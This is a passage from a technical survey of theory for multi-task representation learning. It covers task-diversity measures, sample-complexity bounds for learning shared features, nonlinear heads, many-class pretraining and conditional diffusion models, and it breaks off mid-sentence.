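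One can remove this ambiguity by linearly transforming the learned features before fitting the heads, so that the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance over the training inputs. Any two versions of the features that satisfy this condition differ only by a rotation, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

### How noise and an unknown k distort the estimate

With features on this scale and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, each coordinate of a head fitted to $n$ samples has an error variance of about $\sigma^2/n$. On average, this adds about $\sigma^2/n$ to every eigenvalue. With 100 samples per task and unit noise, heads that all lie on one axis would have an estimated $\nu$ of about 0.01 when the true value is zero. For ten features, that is a tenth of the maximum. One can subtract $\sigma^2/n$ from the estimate, but a true $\nu$ well below $\sigma^2/n$ is still hard to tell from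 zero. Cai and colleagues find that for unit noise, further drops in $\nu$ also do more damage to the recovery of the subspace once $\nu$ is below about $1/n$.

Correlated inputs cause a different problem for methods that fit each task separately on the raw inputs and then find the main directions among the fitted weight vectors. The errors in these vectors are larger in some directions than in others, which can tilt the estimated subspace. Cai and colleagues simulated this with 20 input dimensions, two features and 40 samples per task. As the number of tasks grew from 200 to 204,800, the distance between the estimated and true subspaces leveled off near 0.20. When they first transformed the fitted vectors so that the average error was equal in all directions, the distance fell to about 0.005.

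All of these calculations need a value for $k$. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) notes that almost all related theory assumes $k$ is known, which may be unrealistic, and offers a method based on singular values for when $k is unknown. Cai and colleagues treat $k$ as known and leave the unknown case for future work. The difficulty is separating weak but real directions from noise without losing accuracy on the weak ones.

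A wrong $k$ can bias the estimate of $\nu$ either way. If $k$ is too large, the extra feature fits only noise, and $\nu$ appears to be near zero even when the tasks cover every real feature. Setting $k$ too small is more dangerous, because it can hide a direction that the tasks cover badly. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and the analyst mistakes the third for noise and sets $k=2$, the estimate of $\nu$ rises from 0.01 to 0.49.

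The estimate leaves out any direction that no training task uses. If all ten heads lie on the first axis and the analyst sets $k=1$, the estimated $\nu$ and the condition number are both 1, the best possible values. These values are correct only for new tasks that use the first feature alone.

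## Calculating how many tasks and samples are needed

The error on a new task is at most of order $\delta^2+k/m$, where $\delta$ is the subspace distance. The term $k/m$ depends only on the new task's samples, so making $\delta^2$ much smaller than $k/m$ gains little. In the running example, $k=10$ and $m=100$, so $\delta^2=0.1$ is a sensible target. The data budget is the number of training samples, $nT$, needed to reach this target for a given diversity level $\nu$.

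Unless stated otherwise, the figures below assume $d=1000$, independent standard Gaussian inputs, heads of length one and noise of variance one. They leave out constants and logarithms.

### Recovering the subspace from squared labels

Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a method of moments, which needs no iterative training. It estimates unknown quantities from averages in the data that depend on them.

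1. For every training sample, form the $d$-by-$d$ matrix $y^2xx^\top$.
2. Average these matrices over all $nT$ samples, ignoring which task each sample came from.
3. Take the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Their span is the learned subspace.

A single noiseless task with $y=x_1$ shows why this works. The first diagonal entry of the average matrix is the mean of $x_1^4$, which is 3 for standard Gaussian inputs. Every other diagonal entry is the mean of $x_1^2x_j^2$, which is 1, and the off-diagonal entries are zero. Weighting the samples by $y^2$ therefore makes the matrix largest along the one direction that the task uses. Squaring the label also prevents tasks with opposite heads from cancelling, as they would in an average of $yx$ over all tasks.

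The same calculation for many tasks with noise gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y^2xx^\top\big]=2\,BCB^\top+(1+\operatorname{tr}C)\,I,$$

where $C$ is the task covariance and $\operatorname{tr}C$, the sum of its eigenvalues, is 1 for heads of length one. A direction outside the true subspace has eigenvalue 2, while the weakest direction inside it has eigenvalue $2+2\nu$. With ten evenly used features, $\nu$ is 0.1, so ten eigenvalues equal 2.2 and the other 990 equal 2.

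With finite data, random error in the average matrix blurs this gap. The error is of order $\sqrt{d/(nT)}$, and dividing it by the gap bounds the subspace distance:

$$\delta^2\ \lesssim\ \frac{d}{\nu^2\,nT}.$$

For $\nu=0.1$ and a target of 0.1, this requires a million training samples. The theorem applies once $nT$ exceeds order $d/\nu^2$, or 100,000. The bound depends on $n$ and $T$ only through their product, so the method can succeed with only a few samples per task, far too few to learn any single task.

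This flexibility depends on the Gaussian inputs. If each input were $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $y^2$ would always be 1 in the single-task example, and the average matrix would contain no information about the task.

Tripuraneni and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a $\delta^2$ below the order of

$$\max\Big(\frac{dk}{nT},\ \frac{1}{\nu\,nT}\Big).$$

The first term reflects the $k(d-k)$ numbers needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace, and the second shows that recovery becomes impossible as $\nu$ approaches zero. In the example, the first term is larger and gives a minimum of 100,000 samples, a tenth of what the method of moments requires.

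Simulations with $d=100$ and $k=5$ compared the method of moments with gradient descent on the joint training loss. When each training task and the new task had 25 samples, both methods beat regression on the new task alone, and gradient descent needed far fewer training samples than the method of moments. With 20 tasks and $m=50$, both improved markedly as $n$ grew. With only five samples per task, gradient descent performed poorly, while the method of moments improved slowly as tasks were added.

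Their guarantee for the joint loss requires many more samples than these results suggest are needed. Under the guarantee, every local minimum within a certain bounded region gives an accurate subspace, but for evenly spread heads $nT$ must be at least of order $k^4\max(T,d)$. That is 62,500 samples in the simulated problem, and at least 625 per task once $T$ exceeds $d$. Gradient descent worked well with 25 per task.

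### The price of a guarantee for every new task

The bound of Du and colleagues, $dk/(nT)+k/m$, reaches the target with 100,000 training samples. It requires $n$ to be well above $d$, $m$ well above $k$, $T$ at least $2k$, and $\nu$ within a constant factor of $1/k$. Under covariance dominance with constant $c$, $cn$ must also be at least $m$, and the first term becomes $dk/(c\,nT)$. Twenty tasks with 5,000 samples each satisfy all these conditions when $c=1$.

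That is the average-case bound. For one fixed new task, Du and colleagues prove

$$\frac{k^2d}{nT}+\frac{k^2}{n}+\frac{k}{m}.$$

With the same twenty tasks, the three terms are 1, 0.02 and 0.1, which add up to a bound of 1.12. The signal in the new task has a variance of only 1, so this bound doesn't guarantee better results than always predicting zero. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes a million training samples, or 50,000 per task.

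Published comparisons can obscure this distinction. A table by Ding and colleagues lists a bound of order $dk^2/(nT)$ for the method of Du and colleagues. That is the order for a fixed task, whereas the main theorem of Du and colleagues gives $dk/(nT)$.

### Averaging within each task first

The tenfold gap between the method of moments and the lower bound was due to the method. In *Learning with Shared Representations*, Niu, Su and colleagues (2024) closed the gap for evenly spread heads by averaging the samples within each task before combining tasks.

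If the inputs are isotropic, the mean of $yx$ in a task equals that task's weight vector $Bw_t$. The procedure splits each task's samples in half and averages $yx$ in each half, which gives two estimates of $Bw_t$. Their errors are independent, so the product of the errors averages to zero. The procedure then multiplies the first estimate by the transpose of the second, sums these matrices over the tasks, and takes the top $k$ singular vectors.

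The method of moments adds up $nT$ noisy matrices, while this method adds up only $T$, each from data that are already averaged. On the same scale, the noise in the sum falls from order $\sqrt{nTd}+d$ to order $\sqrt{Td}+d$. With twenty tasks of 5,000 samples, that is a drop from about 11,000 to about 1,100. The resulting bound is

$$\delta^2\ \lesssim\ \frac{\lambda_1 d}{\nu^2\,nT}+\frac{d}{\nu^2n^2T},$$

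where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of the task covariance. If the heads are evenly spread, $\lambda_1$ and $\nu$ both equal $1/k$ and the first term is $dk/(nT)$. Niu and colleagues prove that no method can then do better, apart from logarithmic factors.

Since $\delta^2$ bounds the error for every new head of length one, 100,000 training samples are now enough for the worst new task too. The extra factor of $k$ in Du and colleagues' fixed-task bound is therefore avoidable, at least with isotropic inputs.

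The method needs only two samples per task, but it recovers the span of the vectors $\Sigma_tBw_t$, where $\Sigma_t$ is the input covariance of task $t$. Cai and colleagues point out that when the input covariances differ between tasks, this span can differ from the span of the weight vectors, and the method may then lose features that a new task needs.

### How much a weak direction costs

When the heads are unevenly spread, the first term of that bound exceeds the lower bound of Niu and colleagues by a factor of $\lambda_1/\nu$. Cai and colleagues removed this factor for linear regression in November 2026 and showed that the best achievable order is

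$$\delta^2\ \approx\ \frac{d}{\nu\,nT}+\frac{d}{\nu^2n^2T}.$$

Their method fits each task separately by least squares, applies a correction described below, and takes the main directions among the fitted vectors. The separate fits require $n$ to be at least a constant multiple of $d$. The matching lower bound also requires $T$ to exceed $k$ by a constant factor and $k$ to be at least of order $\log T$.

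The second term divided by the first is $1/(n\nu)$, so the dominant term changes where $n\nu$ is about 1. Noise gives each fitted weight an error variance of about $1/n$, while $\nu$ is the mean square of the true weights along the weakest direction. If $\nu$ is well above $1/n$, the signal in that direction is larger than the noise, and doubling either $n$ or $T$ halves $\delta^2$. If $\nu$ is well below $1/n$, the noise is larger, and doubling $n$ cuts $\delta^2$ to a quarter while doubling $T$ still halves it.

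Cai and colleagues checked this by simulating 50,000 tasks with 1,000 samples each, five inputs and two features, and varying $n\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. The formula predicts that $\delta$ is proportional to $\nu^{-1}$ below the change and to $\nu^{-1/2}$ above it. The fitted exponents were $-0.91$ and $-0.54$.

A second simulation used 20 inputs and 400 samples per task, and only one task used the second feature. As the number of tasks rises from 50 to 1,600, the older bound predicts that $\delta$ grows by a factor of about 5.7, while the new formula predicts a factor of about 2.2. The measured errors followed the new formula more closely.

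The same rate holds for yes-or-no labels if the inputs are isotropic Gaussian and the probability of "yes" is a suitable function of the weighted sum, such as the logistic function. The matching lower bound then holds with only order $k$ samples per task instead of order $d$.

### Why the fitted vectors need whitening

Adding tasks does not remove the tilt that correlated inputs can cause in the estimated subspace. In an example from Cai and colleagues, every task depends only on the first of two inputs, the errors in the two fitted weights have a correlation of 0.5, and $n\nu=1$. As the number of tasks grows, the main direction among the fitted vectors settles 22.5 degrees away from the true one.

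The correction, called whitening, first averages the inverses of the tasks' input covariance matrices to get $\hat S$. Multiplying each fitted vector by $\hat S^{-1/2}$ makes the average error equal in all directions. The learner then finds the top $k$ directions and multiplies them by $\hat S^{1/2}$ to convert them back to the original input coordinates.

Without whitening, the tilt is of order $1/(n\nu)$ when the input covariances are well conditioned. For 5,000 samples per task and $\nu=0.1$, the tilt is about 0.002, so skipping whitening would do little harm. In the simulation where the raw method stalled at a distance of 0.20, $n\nu$ was only 4. Whitening is most useful when tasks have few samples or some direction is weak.

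### A worked budget

If $n\nu$ is well above 1, only the first term of the sharp rate matters. Setting $d/(\nu\,nT)$ equal to $k/m$ gives

$$nT\ \approx\ \frac{d\,m}{k\,\nu}.$$

The noise variance would multiply both sides equally, so it drops out. With $\nu=0.1$, the formula gives 100,000 training samples.

Suppose instead that only one of 50 tasks uses the tenth feature, while the other 49 are spread evenly over the remaining nine. Then $\nu$ is 0.02, and the total rises to 500,000 samples, or 10,000 per task. $\lambda_1$ is $49/450$, or about 0.11, and the older bound would require about 2.7 million samples in total. The table compares the totals that each result implies.

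| Result | $nT$ if $\nu=0.1$ | $nT$ if $\nu=0.02$ | Samples needed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripuraneni and colleagues, method of moments | 1,000,000 | 25,000,000 | any number |
| Du and colleagues, average new task | 100,000 | needs $\nu$ near 0.1 | well above $d$ |
| Du and colleagues, any new task | 1,000,000 | needs $\nu$ near 0.1 | well above $d$ |
| Niu and colleagues | 100,000 | 2,700,000 | at least 2 |
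| Cai and colleagues | 100,000 | 500,000 | a multiple of $d$ |

These figures are more useful for comparing plans than for predicting a particular error. For example, the bound on subspace distance in Niu and colleagues' theorem includes a factor of $\log^3(d+nT)$, which is about 1,500 for 100,000 samples. Cai and colleagues' bound for linear regression has no logarithmic factor, but its constant is unspecified. A pilot study can estimate the constant, and the formula then predicts how the error changes with more data.

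How to divide 100,000 samples among tasks depends on these conditions. If ten features are used evenly, $T$ is at least $2k$ and $n$ is at least $d$ with 20 to 100 tasks, though 100 tasks leaves no margin for the constants. Between 100 and 10,000 tasks, fitting each task separately is no longer reliable, but the method of Niu and colleagues still achieves about the same accuracy if the inputs are isotropic.

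Beyond 10,000 tasks, each task has fewer than ten samples and the second term dominates. With 50,000 tasks of two samples each, that term alone is 0.5. Niu and colleagues therefore advise anyone with a fixed sampling budget to prefer a sufficient number of tasks with many samples each to a large number of tasks with few.

The tasks need not have equal amounts of data either. Niu and colleagues handle unequal sizes by weighting each head in the task covariance by its task's share of the samples. In the example with the rare feature, dividing 500,000 samples equally gives 10,000 to the one task that uses it. One could instead keep that task's 10,000 samples and give each of the other 49 tasks about 1,840. The smallest eigenvalue of the weighted matrix is then 0.1, and a total of 100,000 samples is enough.

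### When the new task is better learned alone

When $m$ exceeds $d$, frozen features are worth using only while $\delta^2$ is well below $d/m$, the error of regression on the new task alone. Tripuraneni and colleagues insert the rate of their method for evenly spread heads, which is $dk/(\nu\,nT)$, and obtain a break-even rule: transfer helps if

$$\frac{nT}{m}\ \gg\ \frac{k}{\nu}.$$

In the running example $k/\nu$ is 100, so 100,000 training samples justify transfer to new tasks with well under 1,000 samples. If a new task has more than that, the features may do harm. Tripuraneni and colleagues gave the new task 2,500 samples and each training task only five, again with $d=100$ and $k=5$, and the transferred features did much worse than regression on the new task alone. In that experiment $k/\nu$ is about 25, so by their rule transfer would have needed well over 12,500 five-sample training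 tasks.

If the method of learning the features achieves the sharp rate, the condition $\delta^2<d/m$ becomes $nT/m>1/\nu$, and the limit in the running example rises from 1,000 new-task samples to about 10,000. Niu and colleagues find the same limit for evenly spread heads, with $m$ well below $nT/k$, provided that each training task has more than about $k$ samples. The rule with $k/\nu$ is safer when the method has only the weaker guarantee. If $nT/m$ is well below $1/\nu$, the lower bound implies that there are problems in which frozen features do worse than regression alone on some new tasks, whatever method learned them.

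If $m$ is below $d$, as with 100 samples and 1,000 weights, the samples cannot determine the weights, and the simplest alternative to transfer is to predict zero every time. This has an excess risk of 1 in the running example. Transfer does better if $d/(\nu\,nT)+k/m$ is below 1, which takes about 11,000 training samples when $\nu=0.1$. The product $\nu\,nT$ therefore has to exceed both $d$ and $m$. When $m$ is in the thousands and the rules disagree, one can fit the new task with and without transfer and compare the errors on held-out samples.

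## Diversity when tasks are nonlinear functions of the features

The eigenvalue measure of diversity depends on linear heads. If a task applies a threshold, a curve or several network layers to the features, there may be no vector of $k$ weights from which to build a task covariance. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, by Tripuraneni and colleagues, therefore defines diversity by comparing errors directly. The definition limits how badly a representation can fail on a new task if it works well on the training tasks.

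### The general condition

Take any candidate representation $\phi'$ that the learner might choose. Let $E_t(\phi')$ be the excess risk on task $t$ when the learner uses the best possible head on $\phi'$. The definition compares two quantities:

$$\bar d(\phi')=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}E_t(\phi'),\qquad d(\phi')=\max_{\text{new tasks}}E_0(\phi').$$

The task-averaged difference $\bar d$ is the average cost, over the training tasks, of using $\phi'$ instead of the true representation. The worst-case difference $d$ is the largest such cost on any new task in a class that the user specifies. The training tasks are $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-diverse if every candidate $\phi'$ satisfies

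$$d(\phi')\ \le\ \frac{\bar d(\phi')}{\nu}+\varepsilon .$$

With $\nu=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, a representation that raises the loss by 0.002 on average across the training tasks can raise it by at most 0.03 on a new task. The condition applies to every candidate representation because we don't know in advance which one the learner will pick.

Watkins, Ullah and colleagues (2023), in *Optimistic Rates for Multi-Task Representation Learning*, explain the purpose of $\varepsilon$. Suppose a representation gives an error of 0.0001 on the training tasks and 0.01 on the new one. Both errors are small, but the second is 100 times the first. Setting $\nu=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ covers this case without multiplying every other error by 100.

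The resulting theorem bounds the excess risk of the two-stage procedure on the new task. Let $P_\phi$ and $P_w$ measure the complexity of the representations and of a single head. For many models these are roughly the numbers of free parameters. Up to constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{P_\phi+T P_w}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{P_w}{m}}+\varepsilon .$$

The part with $P_\phi$ is the error from learning the representation, which uses all $nT$ training samples. The part with $TP_w$ is the error from fitting the training heads. It equals $P_w/n$ under the square root, so adding tasks does not reduce it. The term with $m$ is the error from fitting the new head.

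The proof follows the same steps as in the linear case but uses the diversity condition instead of the eigenvalue argument. Besides realizability and identical input distributions, the theorem assumes that small changes in the features or predictions cause only small changes in the loss.

### Why linear heads lead back to the eigenvalue

For squared error and linear heads, the eigenvalue condition implies the general condition even if the representation is a deep network. Let $M$ be the matrix of average products of the errors left by the best linear prediction of the true features from $\phi'(x)$. If the learner allows large enough weights, a task with head $w$ has $E(\phi')=w^\top M w$.

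If new heads have length at most one, $d(\phi')$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M$. By the argument for linear features, $\bar d(\phi')$ is at least $\nu$ times that eigenvalue, where $\nu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the task covariance. The tasks are therefore $(\nu,0)$-diverse, and we can verify this by examining the $k$-by-$k$ task covariance instead of every possible representation.

### Yes-or-no labels, deep networks and a single score

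Tripuraneni and colleagues apply the theorem to three kinds of model. In the first, labels are yes or no, the features are linear, and the probability of "yes" is a logistic function of $\langle w,\phi(x)\rangle$. The eigenvalue condition still implies diversity, up to a constant factor. The bound is of order

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{\frac{dk^2}{nT}}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}} .$$

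In the running example, with $d=1000$, $k=10$, $\nu=0.1$ and 20 tasks of 5,000 samples, the training part is about 10. Always predicting a probability of one half has an excess risk of at most 0.69, so the guarantee is useless here. Reducing the term with $dk^2$ to $\sqrt{k/m}$, about 0.32 for 100 new-task samples, would take 100 million training samples. In the linear theorems for squared error, 100,000 were enough to balance the two terms.

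For a deep network with linear heads, $\nu$ has the same meaning and the error again falls as $1/\sqrt{nT}$, but the bound also contains the product of the weight limits of all layers except the last. If the network has ten layers and the absolute weights into each unit add up to at most 2, that product is $2^9=512$. Offsetting it takes $512^2$, or about 260,000, times as many samples. The theorem shows that diversity matters for deep networks too, but it can't be used to work out how much data to collect.

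The third model has one feature, a weighted sum of the inputs, and each head is an increasing curve with values between 0 and 1. For example, one severity score might determine a patient's chance of needing intensive care, a transfusion or surgery, each through its own curve. Because a collection of curves has no obvious matrix, Tripuraneni and colleagues consider the convex hull of the training heads, the set of all their weighted averages. They prove $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-diversity with $\nu\ge 1/T$ for any new head that is within $\varepsilon$ of some curve in the hull at every score.

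Without noise, if the new curve is a weighted average of the training curves, the learner can average its fitted curves with the same weights. The resulting absolute error is no larger than the largest training error, which is at most $T$ times the average training error. This explains the $1/T$.

This guarantee is weak for curves far from the hull. Suppose every training curve is flat above a score of 5, while the new curve rises from 0 to 1 between 7 and 8. Any average of the training curves is also flat above 5, so it differs from the new curve by at least 0.5 somewhere, and $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.5. Being near the hull is sufficient for transfer but not necessary. The learner might still do well in this example, because it can learn how the inputs combine into the score from patients with scores below 5.

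### Simple heads in training, deeper heads afterwards

Users often put a more complex head on the new task than on the training tasks. For instance, they may train a network to classify photographs with a linear last layer, then add two new layers to detect objects. Xu and Tewari (2021) prove in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions* that diversity among linear training tasks carries over to such deeper heads.

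The first layer of the new head computes $p$ weighted sums of the features. Each sum could be a linear task, so diversity limits its squared error to $1/\nu$ times the training average. If the remaining layers magnify any change in their input by at most a factor $L$, the new task's error is at most $pL^2/\nu$ times the training average. (Xu and Tewari write $L$ where this calculation gives $L^2$, apparently by mistake.) With $p=10$, $L=2$ and $\nu=0.1$, the factor is 400, so the features have to be very accurate. Fitting a deeper head also takes more samples from the new task.

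Transfer can fail when the training heads are more flexible than the new task's head, because they can compensate for faults in the representation that the new head cannot. Suppose the true features are a house's size and age. Linear heads work equally well on the sum and difference of the two, so training may produce those instead. A new linear head can still recover the size, but a fixed head that outputs the first feature would return the sum instead of the size. For transfer without a fixed error $\varepsilon$, every representation that is optimal for the training tasks must also be optimal for the new one.

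### Narrow heads can require exponentially many tasks

Nonlinear heads can also make diversity very expensive when old and new tasks have heads of the same kind. Xu and Tewari show this with heads built from one ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. An example of such a head is

$$f_w(z)=\max\big(0,\ \langle w,z\rangle-\tfrac78\big),$$

where the feature vector $z$ and the weight vector $w$ have length at most one. If both have length one, the output is zero unless $z$ is within 29 degrees of $w$. Each head is therefore active only on a small cap of the sphere.

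In ten dimensions, the sphere contains 500 points that are all at least 60 degrees apart. No cap contains two of them, so there are at least 100 points where all 400 training heads output zero. The new task's head is centred at one of these points, $u$.

Suppose the true representation maps every input to $u$, while a candidate spreads the inputs evenly over 99 other inactive points. Both correctly predict zero on every training task, so no amount of training data can distinguish them. On the new task, the correct output is always $1/8$. A head on the candidate's features can be active at only one of the 99 points, so it does little better than always predicting zero.

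With linear heads, ten well-spread tasks would have covered all ten features. At the same spacing, the number of points that fit on the sphere grows exponentially with the dimension, reaching 196,560 in 24 dimensions. Xu and Tewari prove that the number of tasks needed for diversity also grows exponentially with $k$. They prove a similar result for other activation functions, including the sigmoid, a smooth step function. If a steep sigmoid head's output is 100 times larger inside its cap than outside, the new-task error can be more than 1,000 times the training error.

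This is a worst case because the caps are tiny and the true representation removes all differences between inputs. A ReLU head without the threshold of $7/8$ is active on half the sphere and gives much more information about the features.

### Lower and upper limits on the number of tasks

A quantity called the eluder dimension extends this argument to other kinds of heads. Russo and Van Roy introduced it to study exploration in reinforcement learning. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each new input can still reveal a difference between functions that agree on all earlier ones. More precisely, two functions in the class may have squared differences that add up to at most $\eta^2$ on the earlier inputs, yet differ by more than $\eta$ on the next. (The full definition also allows any larger tolerance than $\eta$.)

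Xu and Tewari exchange the roles of functions and inputs. They look for the smallest set of heads, of size $q$, such that any two feature vectors with nearly equal outputs on that set have nearly equal outputs on every head. If the number of training tasks $T$ is less than $q$, then for any choice of these tasks there is a new task for which $1/\nu$ is at least $T/2$. With 100 training tasks, the error on such a task can be at least 50 times the training average.

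For linear heads, $q$ is $k$, because outputs along $k$ perpendicular directions determine the feature vector. For the narrow ReLU heads, $q$ is exponential in $k$. For ReLU heads without a threshold, $q$ is of order $k$, because two heads per axis, one in each direction, determine the features. A small $q$ does not guarantee that few tasks are enough, because $q$ gives only a lower bound on the number needed.

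An upper limit comes from the approximate generalized rank. This is the smallest number $r$ for which a fixed list of $r$ functions of the features, $\psi(z)$, can approximate every head by a weighted sum:

$$|f(z)-\langle w_f,\psi(z)\rangle|\le\mu\qquad\text{for every head } f \text{ and feature vector } z .$$

The definition also limits the sizes of $\psi(z)$ and $w_f$. Nonlinear heads then behave like linear heads on $r$ expanded features, and Xu and Tewari conclude that $r$ tasks can be enough, with an additive error of $\mu$. Those tasks must also be well spread, as in the linear case, or $\nu$ will be small.

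For example, a quadratic head on ten features is a weighted sum of 55 squares and products, the ten features and a constant, so $r=66$. The user then needs about 66 varied tasks instead of ten, which is often feasible. The same calculation gives a practical target for the number of tasks if a short list of curves or products can describe the heads.

### Small simulations with nonlinear heads

Xu and Tewari tested whether their conclusions also hold for networks trained by gradient descent, which may not reach the exact minimum that the theorems assume. They used ReLU networks with four inputs and four units per layer, and averaged each result over 100 runs. They trained on one regression task with several outputs instead of several separate tasks. They compared the results with those of a network trained only on the new task's samples.

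One experiment varied the number of outputs while keeping the total number of observed output values at 4,000. As outputs were added, the average error on the new task fell, and so did its variation between runs. More varied training signals therefore helped, even though each output had fewer samples.

Another experiment kept the total depth at six layers and varied how many of them the tasks shared. Sharing helped in every case, and the error was lowest with five shared layers, which left one layer for the new task's head. More samples from the training tasks or the new task also helped, but increasing the training samples from 1,000 to 10,000 made no significant difference.

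In the last experiment, the training heads had one, two or three layers and ended in a ReLU. Pretraining gave no significant benefit at any depth, and the error with two or three layers was somewhat higher than without pretraining. This agrees with the theory, but the one-layer heads had perpendicular weights while the deeper heads had random ones, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of less evenly spread heads. The one-layer result is clearer evidence that the final nonlinearity can remove the benefit of pretraining.

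### One task with many classes

Many widely used networks learn from a single task, which seems to conflict with the requirement of at least $k$ training tasks. *Blessing of Class Diversity in Pre-training* (Zhao, Chen and Du, 2022) resolves this for tasks with many classes. Its main example is a language model that predicts a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. The model chooses from about 30,000 possible answers and typically has 768 to 2,048 features.

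The last layer of such a model has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, and the probability of the class is proportional to $e^{\langle w_c,\phi(x)\rangle}$. The log of the ratio of two classes' probabilities is then $\langle w_c-w_{c'},\phi(x)\rangle$, a linear function of the features. Learning to predict a word from a vocabulary of 30,000 therefore provides information about 29,999 linear functions, as if each were a separate task.

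Zhao and colleagues measure class diversity by the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of $w_cw_c^\top$ over the classes. Dividing this eigenvalue by the number of classes gives the equivalent of $\nu$. They prove that a larger eigenvalue gives a better guarantee on new tasks. The proof is difficult because the usual classification loss becomes almost flat when the model is very confident, so large errors in the scores may hardly change it. They handle this by bounding how quickly the curvature of the loss can change.

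The constants in a related result by Xu and Tewari can be very large. Their result multiplies the factor $1/\nu$ for squared error by at least $2B^2$, where $1/B$ is a lower bound on the true probability of any class. With 30,000 classes, some class has a probability of at most 1/30,000, so $2B^2$ is at least 1.8 billion. Such a bound supports the idea that varied classes help, but it can't be used to predict the error.

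Having many classes is not always enough. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 features and is often trained on 1,000 classes. The differences between 1,000 weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero. The network may still transfer well if new tasks need only the features that the classes use, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

### Faster rates when labels contain little noise

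The square roots in the general bound make it far more pessimistic than the linear theorems. Watkins and colleagues remove them when the best possible predictor has almost no risk. They require a bounded, non-negative loss whose slope changes smoothly. Let $R_0$ be the best possible risk on the new task and $R$ the average best possible risk on the training tasks. For linear features and heads, their bound is of order

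$$\sqrt{R_0\frac{k}{m}}+\frac{k}{m}+\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{R\,a}+a\right)+\varepsilon,\qquad a=\frac{dk^2}{nT}+\frac{k}{n}.$$

If both risks are zero, only the terms without square roots remain. Intuitively, noise can hide small differences between predictors, but without noise every error is evidence against the predictor that made it.

With 20 tasks of 500,000 samples each, $\nu=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0$ and 100 new-task samples, the bound is about 0.2 without noise and about 0.86 if the best possible risk is 0.25 on every task. Clean training labels are especially valuable because the factor $1/\nu$ multiplies their noise term. The bound of Du and colleagues for squared error and linear heads keeps the faster rate even with noise, so it is the better choice for tasks that fit that model.

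### Image generators and other conditional diffusion models

The same condition applies to models that generate data. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, and a conditional one also takes an input, such as a text description, that guides what it produces. *Provable Sample-Efficient Transfer Learning Conditional Diffusion Models via Representation Learning* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) treats the encoder of the description as the shared representation. The head is the network that estimates how to change a noisy sample to make it more probable.

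With the squared error of that estimate as the risk, $(\nu,\varepsilon)$-diversity gives a bound of order

$$\frac{1}{\nu}\left(\frac{P_\phi+TP_w}{nT}+A\right)+\frac{P_w}{m}+\varepsilon .$$

$A$ is the average error that remains even with the best networks in the model class, so the true functions need not be in that class. The contribution of this error on the new task also depends on diversity. For example, if $A$ is 0.001 and $\nu$ is 0.1, this error can contribute 0.01.

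The data saving from reusing a representation is smaller than in linear regression because the head is large. Cheng and colleagues describe a text-to-image system whose text encoder has 4.7 billion parameters and whose remaining network has 2 to 8 billion. Freezing the encoder avoids relearning it, but training the rest of the network still requires enough data from the new task.

Their guarantee for the generated distribution is even weaker, because one term falls only as $(nT)^{-1/(D+2)}$, where $D$ is the number of values that describe the condition. If $D=1000$, halving that term would take $2^{1002}$ times as much data.

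In a simulation, the transferred features helped when new data were scarce. Cheng and colleagues trained on ten random processes, with 1,000 samples each, then used the frozen encoder for a process whose parameter lay between two of the training values. With 20 new samples, the squared error of the estimated average was 3.68, against 10.61 for a model trained from scratch. With 50 samples, the errors were about equal, at 1.90 and 1.77 respectively.

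### What a user can check

Nobody can test the general condition directly, because it covers every representation in the model class and every new task of interest. Cheng and colleagues call it "hard to verify in practice". They also prove a bound for randomly drawn tasks that does not need the condition, but this bound again has a term that shrinks only as the number of tasks grows.

If the training heads are linear, the user can estimate $\nu$ from the fitted heads as before, including the rescaling of the features. For a task with many classes, the weight vectors come from the last layer. The user should first subtract their mean, because adding the same vector to all of them changes the eigenvalues but not the predicted probabilities.

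If a short list of functions describes the nonlinear heads, as the 66 functions do for quadratic heads, the same calculation applies. Otherwise, it is safer to train with linear heads and let the network compute the nonlinear parts as additional features. This raises $k$ and therefore the number of tasks needed.

A direct test is to leave out one training task, learn the representation from the others, and fit a head for the omitted task with plenty of data. Training a large model on that task alone gives an estimate of the best possible risk, and the resulting excess risk can be compared with the average over the training tasks. If the excess risk is 0.2 and the average is 0.01, then $\nu$ cannot exceed 0.05 with $\varepsilon=0$ for any class of new tasks that includes this one. A low ratio of excess risk to the average is weaker evidence for diversity, because it concerns only one representation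 and one task.

Repeating the test from several random starting points makes it more informative. If the resulting networks fit the training tasks equally well but differ widely on the omitted task, the training tasks probably don't determine some feature that the omitted task depends on.

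## Choosing which training tasks to collect data from

Often a user has many possible training tasks and must decide how many samples to collect from each. The best choice depends on whether the user knows what the new task will be. If so, the new task's head only has to be a combination of the training heads, and data on features the new task does not use bring no benefit. If any new task might come, the user should raise the diversity level $\nu$, the smallest eigenvalue of the task covariance, so that no feature stays poorly learned.

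### How the split of samples affects the new task

Suppose training task $t$ gets $n_t$ of the $N$ samples in total, a share of $q_t=n_t/N$. As before, the heads are linear, the inputs have the same distribution in every task, the noise has variance one, and the new head is $w_0=\sum_t a_tw_t$. The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with each task's error $e_t(x)$ weighted by its number of samples, gives

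$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t a_te_t(x)\Big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \Big(\sum_t\frac{a_t^2}{n_t}\Big)\Big(\sum_t n_t\,\mathbb{E}\big[e_t(x)^2\big]\Big).$$

The last factor is of order $k(d+T)$, the number of weights in the joint fit. With the usual cost of fitting the new head, the bound on the excess risk is of order

$$\frac{k(d+T)}{N}\sum_t\frac{a_t^2}{q_t}+\frac{k}{m}.$$

Several combinations of the training heads may produce the same $w_0$, and the bound holds for all of them. The best combination reduces the sum to

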